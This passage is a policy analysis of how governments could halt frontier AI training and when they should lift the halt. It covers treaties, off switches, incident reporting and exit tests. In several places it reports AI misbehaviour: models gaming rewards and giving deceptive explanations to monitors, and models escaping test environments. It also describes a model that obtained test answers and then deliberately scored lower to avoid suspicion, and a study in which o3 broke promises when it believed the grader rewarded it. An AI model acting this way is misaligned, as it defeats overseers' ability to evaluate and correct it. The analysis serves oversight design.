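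These attacks have the clearest exit rule in the draft. The attacking country must publish the conditions under which it will stop, and may not use the operation to change the regime or take territory. It must stop once any one of three conditions is met: the coalition certifies that the prohibited work has ceased, the chips have been surrendered or destroyed, or the attacking country itself decides that the threat has passed. Like California's proposed rescission rule, the certification rule would let the country under attack pause its training run and resume it after the attack ended.

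### Who could end the halt

The agreement as a whole has unlimited duration, and none of its articles sets conditions for raising the limits. The council would hold a review conference every three years.

The technical body could propose a higher limit, which would take effect unless the United States or China vetoed it. The two governments could also amend the agreement by consensus without asking any other member. They could therefore agree to lift the halt for the whole world, but either could keep it in place indefinitely by refusing. Scher and colleagues see the consensus requirement as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the limits. In an urgent case the director-general could change a limit alone, but only for 30 days.

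Outside the treaty text, they suggest some conditions for lifting the limits:

- a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems;
- an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models;
- a cautious development project under global monitoring.

World leaders might add other conditions for lifting the halt, such as a plan for mass unemployment. The halt could last decades. Because the conditions are only suggestions, the council would have no duty to lift any part of the halt even if the world met all of them.

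The earlier version had almost the opposite problem. Ten of its 15 council members made a quorum, so as few as six countries could approve a proposal to raise the limit, perhaps far enough to make the ban meaningless. But the ban would have been very hard to repeal, because a single country's objection could block a formal amendment.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a five-year term for an AI treaty, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The members would have to agree to these conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Finke examined eight international agreements on weapons and the environment and found that none sets conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose.

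The main difference is that in a deadlock, the halt continues under MIRI's draft but eventually lapses under Finke's plan. A country that wanted to resume training could therefore reject every condition proposed under Finke's plan and wait for the halt to lapse. Finke also points out that developers expecting a fixed end date could spend the time preparing for bigger runs. MIRI's default makes more sense if superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes, but the treaty could at least require the council to publish conditions for lifting the halt and vote on them at each three-year review.

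### How a country could leave

Under MIRI's draft treaty, the halt would still apply to a country that withdrew. A member may withdraw on 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. During that year it must give up all its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment, or let the coalition disable them. If it later tries to build superintelligence, the remaining members may still attack it.

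The coalition might be able to make a small country hand over its chips when it withdraws, but nobody could easily make the United States or China do so. The withdrawal article also does not suspend a departing council member's veto during the notice year. If the United States or China left, the coalition would probably collapse. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty survived after North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, but the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended when the United States left in 2002, because Russia had no remaining partner. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, one signatory's notice could end the agreement for everyone, and Japan eventually gave that notice.

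Finke would shorten the notice period for withdrawal to four months, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far, because a country outside the treaty could get enough chips to catch up while members waited to leave. MIRI's longer period gives inspectors time to remove or disable the departing country's hardware. Four months is too short for that work, but the longer period gives an outside country more time to catch up.

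### One institution that may train

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a revision of a 2023 proposal, would stop companies from doing the most advanced training but let one international institution, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), continue. MAGIC would hire leading researchers from every member country and run the world's only project to build artificial general intelligence. Everyone else would be barred from training runs above 10^24 operations. For runs between a second, lower limit and 10^24, companies would need to show affirmative evidence of safety. Smaller projects could proceed as usual.

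If MAGIC found a reliable way to build advanced AI safely after ten years, the proposal would let it build that AI once its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence that it was safe. A company that wanted to use the same method would still face the ban. Miotti gives no date or finding that would open large-scale training to anyone else, so MAGIC would have a permanent monopoly.

MAGIC would also set the limit that keeps competitors out. It would probably have to lower the limit as methods improved, which would extend the monopoly to smaller and smaller projects. Governments would meet at least once a year to discuss changes and could insist on a higher limit. But they would depend on MAGIC for advice, since it would employ many of the people qualified to judge whether a company could train safely.

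There is a good argument for having only one project. Like the government project that Hastings-Woodhouse considers, MAGIC would have no commercial competitors, so it could stop for a year to investigate a fault. Researchers could also study powerful models during the halt, which would be difficult under MIRI's limits without generous exceptions.

MIRI's halt might end in a similar monopoly, since its suggested conditions for ending the halt include a globally monitored development project. Finke considers this option and assumes that the original limits would still apply to everyone outside the project. The members would still have to agree on when the project must stop. If the treaty required a particular country to take part before the halt could end, that country could prolong the halt by refusing.

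### Building the off switch first

Governments could also prepare for a halt without committing to one. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose first building an off switch, meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to restrict dangerous AI internationally. They expect a halt to follow. The AI Kill Switch Act would require each company to be able to stop its own models, but an international off switch would have to work across many companies in several countries at once.

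Officials would first need to know where the chips are. Scher and colleagues expect that countries could register clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day of an agreement, because data centers that large are visible from space and use enormous amounts of power. Clusters of about 100 chips might take 100 days, and the smallest ones the agreement covers might take two years. Smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so officials who relied on sales records alone would miss many chips.

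Inspectors would also need a way to tell what the chips are doing, because data centers may run models for customers but may not train new frontier models. Special hardware might eventually make it possible to check this remotely. For now, inspectors would need physical access, and governments would have to train them before an emergency. The United States and China would also need a hotline and laws that let officials act on what the inspectors find.

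Miotti wants governments to hold a drill every few months in which they contact a developer and take a product such as ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. The drills would annoy customers, but they would show whether officials had the right phone numbers and whether the company could do what it had promised.

The design of the switch also affects who can end a halt. Scher and colleagues mention two mechanisms that the draft does not require. Mutual kill switches would let the United States and China each permanently disable the other's data centers. Licensing locks would make new chips stop working unless several countries kept approving them. A halt would then be easy to start but hard to end, because each country could withhold its approval long after the danger had passed. Governments should therefore agree on the rules for switching chips back on before they install the locks.

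*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* advises against merely preparing for a halt, because the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer in time. But a government that would not agree to a halt today might still pay to locate chips and train inspectors. MIRI's later draft includes a staged plan that starts with this kind of work and then adds binding limits.

### Would the authority ever give up its power?

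Critics worry that a body strong enough to enforce a worldwide halt would never let it end. The AI researcher Nora Belrose thinks the global government needed for enforcement would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, which would be an existential catastrophe. Belrose also predicts in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that lifting a halt would become a culture war issue with little connection to the state of safety research.

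Belrose refers readers to Matthew Barnett (not MIRI's Peter Barnett) for a longer version of this argument. Matthew Barnett expects temporary bans to become permanent by default, as happened in Germany, where a three-month moratorium on nuclear power in 2011 became part of a complete phase-out. If an AI might hide its intentions, nobody may ever be able to prove that resuming is safe. Meanwhile, better chips and methods would make dangerous training cheaper every year. Officials would have to watch large data centers at first, then small ones, and eventually ordinary computers. Barnett thinks that enforcing a ban for more than a few decades would plausibly require a worldwide police state, though he says he is uncertain.

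A treaty to halt frontier training could lead to a dictatorship even if nobody wanted one. Officials could ask for each new power because the last one had stopped working, and after thirty years there would be many powers to dismantle.

Ending the halt could also be dangerous. Belrose estimated that if chip performance per dollar kept doubling every two and a half years, as it had in the past, it would be 16 times higher after ten years and 256 times higher after twenty. If governments lifted the halt all at once, developers could use all of that improvement immediately, and AI might advance too quickly for anyone to correct its faults. This risk would grow each year the halt lasted, giving cautious officials a stronger reason to extend it.

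MIRI's drafts partly address this by restricting research on better chips and better training methods. Factories could still make more of the existing chips, so some of the jump would remain, and the council would need to raise the limit gradually.

Scher and colleagues also answer the charge of authoritarianism. They accept that governments could abuse the powers to track chips and researchers, but think the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence with almost no public oversight. Governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict the publication of nuclear research, and the agreement could limit abuse through narrow powers, transparency and shared control. This is a good reply if superintelligence is close and a few people would control it. It is weaker on why a government would later give up powers it had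 found useful.

Other supporters point to technologies that ordinary rules have held back for decades without a police state, such as human cloning and, in the United States, new nuclear power plants. But a nuclear plant is hard to hide because of its size, while a training run that takes a data center today might one day need only a computer that fits on a desk.

How intrusive a halt would be therefore depends largely on whether the research ban worked. If it did, governments would have to monitor data centers and perhaps tens of thousands of specialists, which is intrusive for those people but far from a police state. If the ban failed, ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try. Governments would then have to let the halt fail or build something close to what Matthew Barnett describes.

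The objection also applies differently to the two proposed institutions. MIRI's technical body would have no army, and the United States and China would fund it and could dismiss its head, so it could hardly refuse to close. The two governments are the greater worry, because they might want to keep deciding how much AI every other country may have. Requiring both to renew the agreement every few years would reduce that risk but make it easier for the halt to lapse too early. MAGIC would have more power of its own. Its members could vote to close it, but if its research had succeeded, it would control a more capable AI than any of them had.

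## Should the outside body only stop the project, or also reform the developer?

A treaty like MIRI's would halt frontier training at every company, whatever each had done. When the danger comes from one developer, the outside body has to decide whether stopping the project is enough or the company must change too. Hardly any writers have argued this question directly. Most propose a set of powers, and readers have to infer from those how far they think a mandate should reach.

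### Two papers on stopping AI systems

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez analyzes any stopping power by asking what can physically be interrupted, who may order it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. He would let an agency order cloud companies and similar firms to cut off a dangerous agent, with each order giving reasons and conditions for resuming. This resembles a conditional restart, but that is an inference, because Perez does not discuss reforming the developer, and an order to a cloud company could not do that anyway.

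Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents from a public database of AI harms. In 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nothing stopped the system. He then looked at cases where an agentic system could have had a way to be stopped but didn't. Thirty of them lacked the technology, and only five lacked the legal authority. The 30 include cars and robots, so they are a rough guide to frontier models. Still, they show a weakness in the minimal mandate, because an official with full legal authority cannot stop a system that was built without a way to stop it. Some other law has to make developers build the off switch in advance.

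*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containment from threat neutralization, though "stopping the project" can refer to both. Containment cuts an AI system off from the data centers, networks or power it needs, while threat neutralization removes whatever made it dangerous. If officials lift containment before neutralizing the threat, they face the same danger as before.

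He recommends different measures for different failures. When AI systems get out of control by accident, for example by reacting to each other too quickly, automatic circuit breakers can disconnect them and then reset, as stock exchanges do when prices crash. When a system is working against its controllers, officials should keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone, because a contained system might have hidden copies of itself on consumer devices, set to restart when the news reports that restrictions are easing.

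The evasive model in the invented case belongs in the second group. Under a minimal mandate, the outside body would contain the model but leave the developer to neutralize it. Gruetzemacher's framework concerns the AI system, not the company, so it supports, again by inference, a power to investigate and demand repairs, but it gives no reason to replace anyone.

### The case for only stopping the project

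Officials can often see that something is dangerous long before they know why. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, within days of the aircraft's second fatal crash and before anyone had established the cause. If the agency had first needed a plan for reforming Boeing, the planes would have kept flying. The FAA later used a separate power to set conditions for the planes' return. According to Perez, they flew again only after a software change, new pilot training and recertification, and the FAA did not lift the order until November 2020. The need for speed is therefore a good reason to decide on the halt first, but not a reason to deny the authority other powers.

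A narrow order may also be easier to defend in court. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, the Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A federal judge blocked the suspension because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. An order to reform a company would need evidence about its management, which officials are unlikely to have on the first day.

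The drilling case also supports reform, because the order that lost in court was a pure halt. It failed because it covered too many rigs, and a reform order based on evidence about one company might have done better. The halt was also harsh. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

American law raises a further problem for some halts. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that restricting the open release of a model, or customers' access to it, would be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it takes place. Courts rarely allow such bans. The objection seems weaker against an order to stop a training run, because training publishes nothing. The paper also argues that any such authority must come from Congress, which applies to both halts and reforms.

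The outside body may also lack the competence to reform a developer. An inspector can confirm that chips have stopped, but few officials could redesign a developer's safety department. Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that states often lack the resources and expertise to handle serious national security risks from AI. One answer is to hire people before they are needed. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock argue in *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026) that governments should aggressively build this capacity now.

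Deciding when to halt a project takes expertise as well. Commerce shut down Fable 5 after a jailbreak that, by Anthropic's account, produced nothing that much weaker models could not produce. A body that lacks the skill to order repairs may also lack the skill to order a halt. Lack of expertise is a better argument against letting the body choose a company's executives, since an agency can establish that a monitor fails without knowing who should run the company. It could specify the result it requires and let the developer choose the method. The testers would have to keep their tests secret, though. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI startup, warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that developers might game any benchmark used for regulation.

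Political abuse is the most serious worry. If the outside body could remove executives, a president with a grudge could use that power to put friends in charge of a company whose models millions of people rely on. Narrow powers can also be abused. In June, Commerce had no power to reform Anthropic, yet it obtained lasting commitments by keeping the company's products offline. Published rules and a hearing might have protected Anthropic better than the order's narrow scope did. But a wrongly appointed chief executive can do damage for years, longer than a wrongful halt that someone can lift. The risk of abuse is therefore a strong reason to withhold the power to appoint managers, but a much weaker reason to withhold the power to require a working monitor.

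### Would companies hide incidents?

If a company could lose its independence for reporting a fault, its staff might stop looking for faults or stop writing them down. Companies already keep quiet even without this threat. Perez notes that Anthropic did not disclose its February rollback or its April freeze on training tasks when they happened. It described both on August 31.

The law often allows developers not to report incidents. According to Arnold and Llerena, California, New York and Illinois use the same four categories of reportable incident, and three of these require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth narrowly covers models that deceive their developers. These laws may therefore not have required OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face, which it chose to disclose.

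Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. They add that a reporting duty can backfire if it covers only what a company's risk assessments find and no rule says how thorough those must be, because the company then has a reason to do them badly or skip them. A harsher mandate would presumably give companies more reason both to withhold information and to neglect their risk assessments.

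The more the remedies would cost a company, the larger the penalty for hiding an incident must be to make reporting worthwhile. Suppose a company thinks an incident has a 30% chance of coming out anyway, and that the remedies would cost it $1 billion. If it hides the incident and officials find out, it pays the $1 billion plus a penalty. A company that cared only about money would report the incident if 30% of that total were more than $1 billion, which requires a penalty above about $2.3 billion. If the authority could also break up the company, bringing the cost of the remedies to $10 billion, the penalty would have to exceed about $23 billion. But if inspectors and whistleblowers then raised the chance of discovery to 80%, a penalty of just over $2.5 billion would be enough.

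A wide mandate therefore needs strong inspection powers, or it may leave officials knowing less than a narrow one would. Arnold and Llerena suggest several ways to make reporting less burdensome, including confidentiality, a short initial notice with details later, and anonymous reports combined with others. Anonymity suits near misses, but if a model is evading its monitor today, officials need to know whose model it is.

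*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes combining incident reporting and government countermeasures in one system. This would speed up the response, but every report would then go to people who could act against the company that sent it. A legislature could reduce the risk to companies that report by reserving changes of management for those that hid an incident or ignored repeated warnings, so that reporting a fault promptly would make a company less likely to face the harshest remedies.

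### The case for reforming the developer

Some of the best recent evidence for a wider mandate comes from developers' own staff. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, draws on more than two dozen sources, who described a widening gap between what the models can do and what people can control. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, one worry was that reinforcement learning teaches models to game their rewards and get around guardrails. Another was that the most advanced internal models gave deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

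Some sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Several worried that executives would put profit ahead of safety and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, had lost touch with how severe the risks were. These opinions are anonymous, and IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the report includes no response from executives to the charge about profits. The opinions give an investigator good reason to look at how these companies make decisions, but they would not justify dismissing anyone.

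If the sources are right about reinforcement learning, the cause of the danger would remain after a halt. A developer that restarted with the same training tasks would probably get another model that games them, but the remedy is to fix the tasks. The cause may not be specific to one company, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all reported models escaping test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by models during its own cyber tests. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the rest came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. The companies may really differ, or the institute may have tested Mythos more. If the whole industry shares the fault, common rules would do more good than restructuring one developer.

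The weights also survive a halt, but an authority can deal with them without interfering with the company's management. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo app Everalbum to delete a face recognition model it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent, along with the data derived from users' faces. The check on the deletion was weak because the commission relied on the company's sworn statement. Perez points out that outsiders cannot easily confirm a deletion when weights are so quick to copy. An authority that wanted to be sure would need continuing access to the developer's systems, which goes beyond a one-time check that the chips have stopped.

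The need for access grows as models become more capable. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on MIRI's draft treaty, would let today's models keep running. But once a catastrophically dangerous model existed, governments would have to monitor its use too, even on small clusters of chips.

Orders about public access don't cover models the public never sees, such as the exploratory ones that Anthropic told Axios it routinely trains. When Mills asked about keeping models in-house, an Anthropic spokesperson said this "doesn't make it safe". This is a strong objection to the kind of order Commerce issued in June. But a legislature could meet it by writing halt orders that cover internal use, as the FRONTIER Act does, and by giving officials regular information about unreleased models. Neither step would require changing who owns or runs the company.

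Commercial pressure is harder to remedy. Marks, a departing Anthropic researcher quoted by Fortune (2026), blamed the companies' decision to keep building on this pressure and on their fear of less responsible competitors. A halt would remove neither, and a new board might not either, because it would face the same competitors and investors. Marks also thought that more senior employees were more worried, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that executives are out of touch. If senior people share the fear and still carry on, replacing them with others who share it may change little. Public ownership would change the incentives, but it would give the government a financial reason to avoid a halt.

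OpenAI's pause last summer suggests that a developer can change course without an outsider restructuring it. According to Axios, Sam Altman wrote that the company had always promised to act if its models' abilities outran its safety work. But it paused only after the break-in at Hugging Face.

Reforming the company is most clearly justified when its managers knew about a danger and ignored it. In that case, a repaired monitor will probably fail again, because the same people will decide how much to spend on it and whether to believe its alerts. Davis-Besse's operator had to reform its management for a similar reason. A former OpenAI safety employee cited by Tom's Hardware considers the company's safety culture inherently broken and wants Silicon Valley to bring in experts from nuclear engineering and aviation.

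In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Their argument fits a mandate to examine how a company behaves, but it is only an inference that they would support intervening in its management after an emergency.

Investigators could check many of the claims on both sides:

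| Factual claim | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Wider powers delay the first order | Compare how long agencies with and without repair powers took to act after an alarm. |
| Harsher remedies make companies hide faults | See whether inspectors find more unreported faults after a law becomes stricter. |
| Officials cannot judge a developer's management | Give two teams the same records and see whether they reach the same conclusions. |
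| The fault belongs to one company | Run the same tests, the same number of times, on several developers' models. |
| Executives ignored warnings | Compare the dates of the warnings with board minutes, budgets and release decisions. |
| The model has really stopped | Compare the developer's logs with records from its cloud and power companies. |

How much political abuse a country should risk to prevent a catastrophe depends partly on how much its citizens trust their government, so no amount of checking will settle it.

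### One body to stop, another to reform

Under a middle position, an emergency official could stop the project but not reform the company. A different body, such as a court or a regulator, could later order reform after giving notice, hearing evidence and letting the company reply.

This division has advantages. The official who orders the halt cannot use it to extract unrelated concessions, provided the law forbids bargaining over them. A company that reports an incident faces a halt and possibly an investigation, but the person who receives the report cannot remove the company's chief executive. The reforming body gets months to read documents and question witnesses.

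It also guards against an agency's reluctance to admit its own mistakes. The FAA had certified the 737 MAX, and Perez counts the certification process as part of what went wrong. The FAA was the last of the world's main aviation regulators to ground the plane. An AI agency that had approved a model might be slow to stop it for the same reason. But this isn't inevitable, since Commerce halted Fable 5 after its own testers had reportedly cleared it.

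American courts already supervise companies for years, as they did with Microsoft after its antitrust case. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) considers what courts should do when government agencies misuse AI. A court could begin with an injunction aimed at the specific failure and move to structural measures, such as outside audits, when the problem is systematic. Although the paper is about agencies, an outside body reforming a developer could follow the same order.

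Court supervision can be slow, however, and the company carries out the reforms itself. When a judge told Apple to let apps link to outside payment pages, Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on the purchases, limited where the links could appear and added a warning screen. The judge held Apple in contempt in April 2025. An appeals court upheld that finding but narrowed the remedy, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case. An AI developer could train several generations of models during a dispute that long.

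### The gap between them

The worst problem with two bodies is the gap between one finishing and the other starting. Perez illustrates it with a railway accident. One night in July 2013, a train carrying oil was standing on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, held by hand brakes and air brakes. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. But the air brakes needed a running locomotive to keep up their pressure. The train rolled into the town shortly afterwards, and 47 people died. Perez argues that the law must govern the condition in which people leave a stopped system. The case also shows that a stop can remove a safeguard even when people carry it out correctly.

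Suppose that in the invented case the emergency official can halt the training run for 45 days, but the regulator needs four months to hold a hearing. The developer can then restart on day 46 with the monitor still broken. The halt could also last too long, if the official keeps renewing it while waiting for the regulator's findings and the regulator doesn't hurry because the model is off.

The US government is already beginning to have this problem. The June 2026 executive order gives AI security tasks to five senior officials without naming a leader, according to Perez, and none of the five was involved in stopping Anthropic's models. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems spread the power to halt a system among four parties, three of them private. The rules specify who must notify whom, but not who must confirm that the system has stopped.

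Information can also fail to pass from one body to the other. The emergency official will have the logs, and the regulator will need them. Arnold and Llerena complain that some state laws restrict the sharing of what officials learn about companies' internal use of AI. A law that split the roles would have to make the official preserve the evidence and hand it over within days. Both bodies could use the same engineers to avoid working out the model's behavior twice.

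It would also help if the emergency official dealt with the model, including repairs to the specific fault that caused the halt, and the regulator dealt with the company. If the official may only halt the project, nobody can require a new monitor until the regulator has finished. In the invented case, the official would stop the run, withdraw the earlier checkpoint and refuse a restart until outside testers had failed to defeat the new monitor. The regulator would investigate whether executives had ignored the engineer's warnings, and could order changes in management months later, even if the model was running again by then.

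The line between the two jobs will sometimes be unclear. For example, a monitor might keep failing because the people who maintain it report to the head of sales, so the official could not fix the model without changing the company. The official could then ask the regulator for a temporary order moving the team, and the regulator would have to answer within a few days. This arrangement gives the emergency official more power than a minimal mandate would, which adds some risk of abuse. But it prevents a dangerous model from legally restarting unrepaired, and the official, who can act without a hearing, still has no power to remove executives.

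## When should the outside body withdraw?

Whoever halts a dangerous project, whether a single agency or an emergency official working with a regulator, eventually has to decide when to lift the restrictions. A legislature can tie that decision to a date, a list of repairs, a safety case or a new round of tests. Under California's proposal, the decision depends instead on whether an imminent danger has passed, a condition that a successful halt could meet on its first day. The table compares the first four conditions by who has to prove something and how someone might cheat.

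| Exit test | Who must prove what | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | The developer proves nothing. The authority must justify any extension. | The developer waits, and prepares a bigger run in the meantime. |
| Completed repairs | The developer proves that it has done each job. The authority has to have listed the right jobs. | The developer meets the wording of each item without fixing the fault. |
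| A safety case accepted by an independent board | The developer proves that resuming is acceptably safe. | The developer selects favorable evidence, or its political allies select favorable board members. |
| Passing new evaluations | The developer needs a pass, but in practice the testers have to find any remaining fault. | The developer trains the model on similar tests, or the model recognizes the test. |

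### Dates and repair lists

A fixed end date protects a developer from an outside body that never withdraws. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac entered conservatorship with no end date and have been in it for 18 years.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would let a senior federal official immediately halt development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, in which case it would stay in force while the court considered the request, up to a fixed limit. The court could uphold the order only with substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

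Three days is enough time to stop a run and copy the logs, but too little to find out why the model in the hypothetical case evades its monitor. The government would go to court with little more than one engineer's report, and the developer would not have to prove anything.

ARI proposes that, when there is no emergency, development or deployment should stop if the developer and the government disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough, and resume only once they settle the dispute. In an emergency, delay would instead favor the developer, so a developer might prefer officials to call a problem an emergency.

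A repair list requires the developer to show that it has done each job, as at Davis-Besse and Wells Fargo. A lot depends on the wording. If the list requires the invented developer to rebuild its monitor, the company can comply by installing new software that the model defeats within a week. If the list requires a monitor that outside testers cannot defeat, the developer has to pass a test, which has all the usual weaknesses of testing.

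To stop the authority from adding items indefinitely, a legislature could allow new ones only for faults discovered since the last version.

### A safety case before a board

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a government-run AI project keep a halted run off until the technical team has persuaded the project's board to restart it. This is the strictest of the four tests because all the uncertainty counts against resuming. The supermajority she suggests would make it stricter still. If four of five board members had to agree, two doubters could block a restart.

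The board would also decide how much risk is acceptable. Her model is nuclear regulation, in which a reactor's designer must show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. An AI developer has no comparable way to calculate risk, so the board would mostly judge the quality of the developer's argument.

The evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) found how difficult this is when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI systems that speed up AI research. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and poorly framed questions. But METR accepted the conclusion on other evidence.

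If the work is acceptably safe but the developer's case for restarting it is missing an argument, the board could reject the case and make the developer write a better one, which would delay the work. It could instead supply the missing argument itself and approve the restart. The board may be tempted to do this when everyone is in a hurry, but the test was meant to make the developer justify the restart.

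The people who write a safety case also want the board to accept it. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes that a separate team with no responsibility for managing the risk estimate the probability of a catastrophe before each major step. The board could compare this estimate with the safety case and ask why they differed.

### Passing the test again

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer would stop training and deploying it, and other developers would stop work on similar models. The developers would resume once they had analyzed the problem, added safeguards and reached a safety threshold.

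Alaga and Schuett described four versions of a coordinated pause, ranging from purely voluntary to legally required. They thought the most promising version was for all developers to share one auditor and restart only with its permission. Developers did not coordinate like this in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI paused and Anthropic maintained that it had no need to.

Their most useful idea for an exit test is that the threshold for resuming should be higher than the threshold for stopping. The model might have to pass harder and more varied tests than the ones it failed. One reason is that a dangerous model can pass a test by luck. If it has a one-in-five chance of passing and the developer may try five times, it has a 67% chance of passing at least once. An authority should therefore limit the number of attempts and count all of them.

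Alaga and Schuett also warned that developers who run their own tests can keep their models below the danger threshold, intentionally or not. Outside testers with secret tests would reduce that problem, but a newer one would remain, because the model itself may adjust its behavior to suit whoever is grading it.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training, to find out whether the model did what its developer intended or what it believed the grader would reward. Ordinary tests cannot distinguish the two, because a grader usually rewards what the developer intends.

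The researchers therefore changed what the model believed by training two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described company leaders who valued honesty and a grader that rewarded finishing the task no matter what. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

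A version of the model from late in the training run broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. More training had apparently made the model's behavior depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

An inspector who gave the late version an obvious honesty test might have seen a rate close to the 9%. The same model could have behaved very differently when being honest seemed to mean losing a reward. These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures do not describe any model on sale, but a regulator would often deal with unfinished models like these.

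Passing a test can be very weak evidence that a model is well-behaved. For example, inspectors might think it equally likely that a model is well-behaved and that it only seeks approval. If a well-behaved model would pass their test 99% of the time and an approval-seeking one 95% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the model only seeks approval from 50% to about 49%. A failure would raise it to 83%.

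Training a model to pass a particular test may teach it only what graders want in that setting, and reading its written reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about grading in about 5% of sampled training episodes, when neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. They also describe a version of Claude Mythos that gained unauthorized access to a test's answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks."

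As part of its exit test, an authority could require a model to behave much the same whatever it believes about the grader, and check this with the researchers' method. When the researchers trained a model to please a known party, the method correctly identified that party. Testers would need permission to retrain copies of the weights, which few developers would give to outsiders voluntarily.

### What the developer lets an assessor see

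Whichever test the authority uses, most of the evidence will come from the developer. METR's work at Anthropic in the fall of 2026 is an example of this dependence with a cooperative developer. METR set out to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5.

METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

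*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic had the right to remove anything from the published version of METR's work, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Infobae reports that METR admitted the public has to trust its judgment more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster.

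A company can reasonably hide the details of its report from competitors, but a regulator deciding whether to lift a halt should see the full report, even if it can publish only a summary.

In a few cases, Anthropic also withheld information from METR because it considered it too sensitive. These gaps could matter, because METR changed its mind several times about what might slow Anthropic's progress as it received more detailed information. If it had stopped after the first batch of data, it might have reached a different conclusion. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR also compared the risk report Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public version understated the acceleration.

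The developer in the invented case would have stronger reasons than Anthropic did to be selective about what it shared, because any document might prolong the halt. An authority could counter this by treating missing evidence as a reason to stay. For example, if the developer withheld the logs from the third week of training, the authority would assume that the model had been evading its monitor that week.

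### Is another month worth it?

None of the four tests takes account of what the halt costs. An authority can compare costs and benefits with a simple rule: stay another month only if

*fall in the probability of relapse × loss from a relapse > cost of the month*

A relapse here means that the danger returns after the authority leaves and causes the harm the authority was trying to prevent. The table assumes that a month costs $1 billion, including lost sales, idle chips and customers' lost use of the model.

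| Relapse probability, now and after another month | Loss from a relapse | What the month is worth | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 6% | $50 billion | $2 billion | Stay |
| 6% to 5% | $50 billion | $0.5 billion | Leave |
| 6% to 5% | $5 trillion | $50 billion | Stay |

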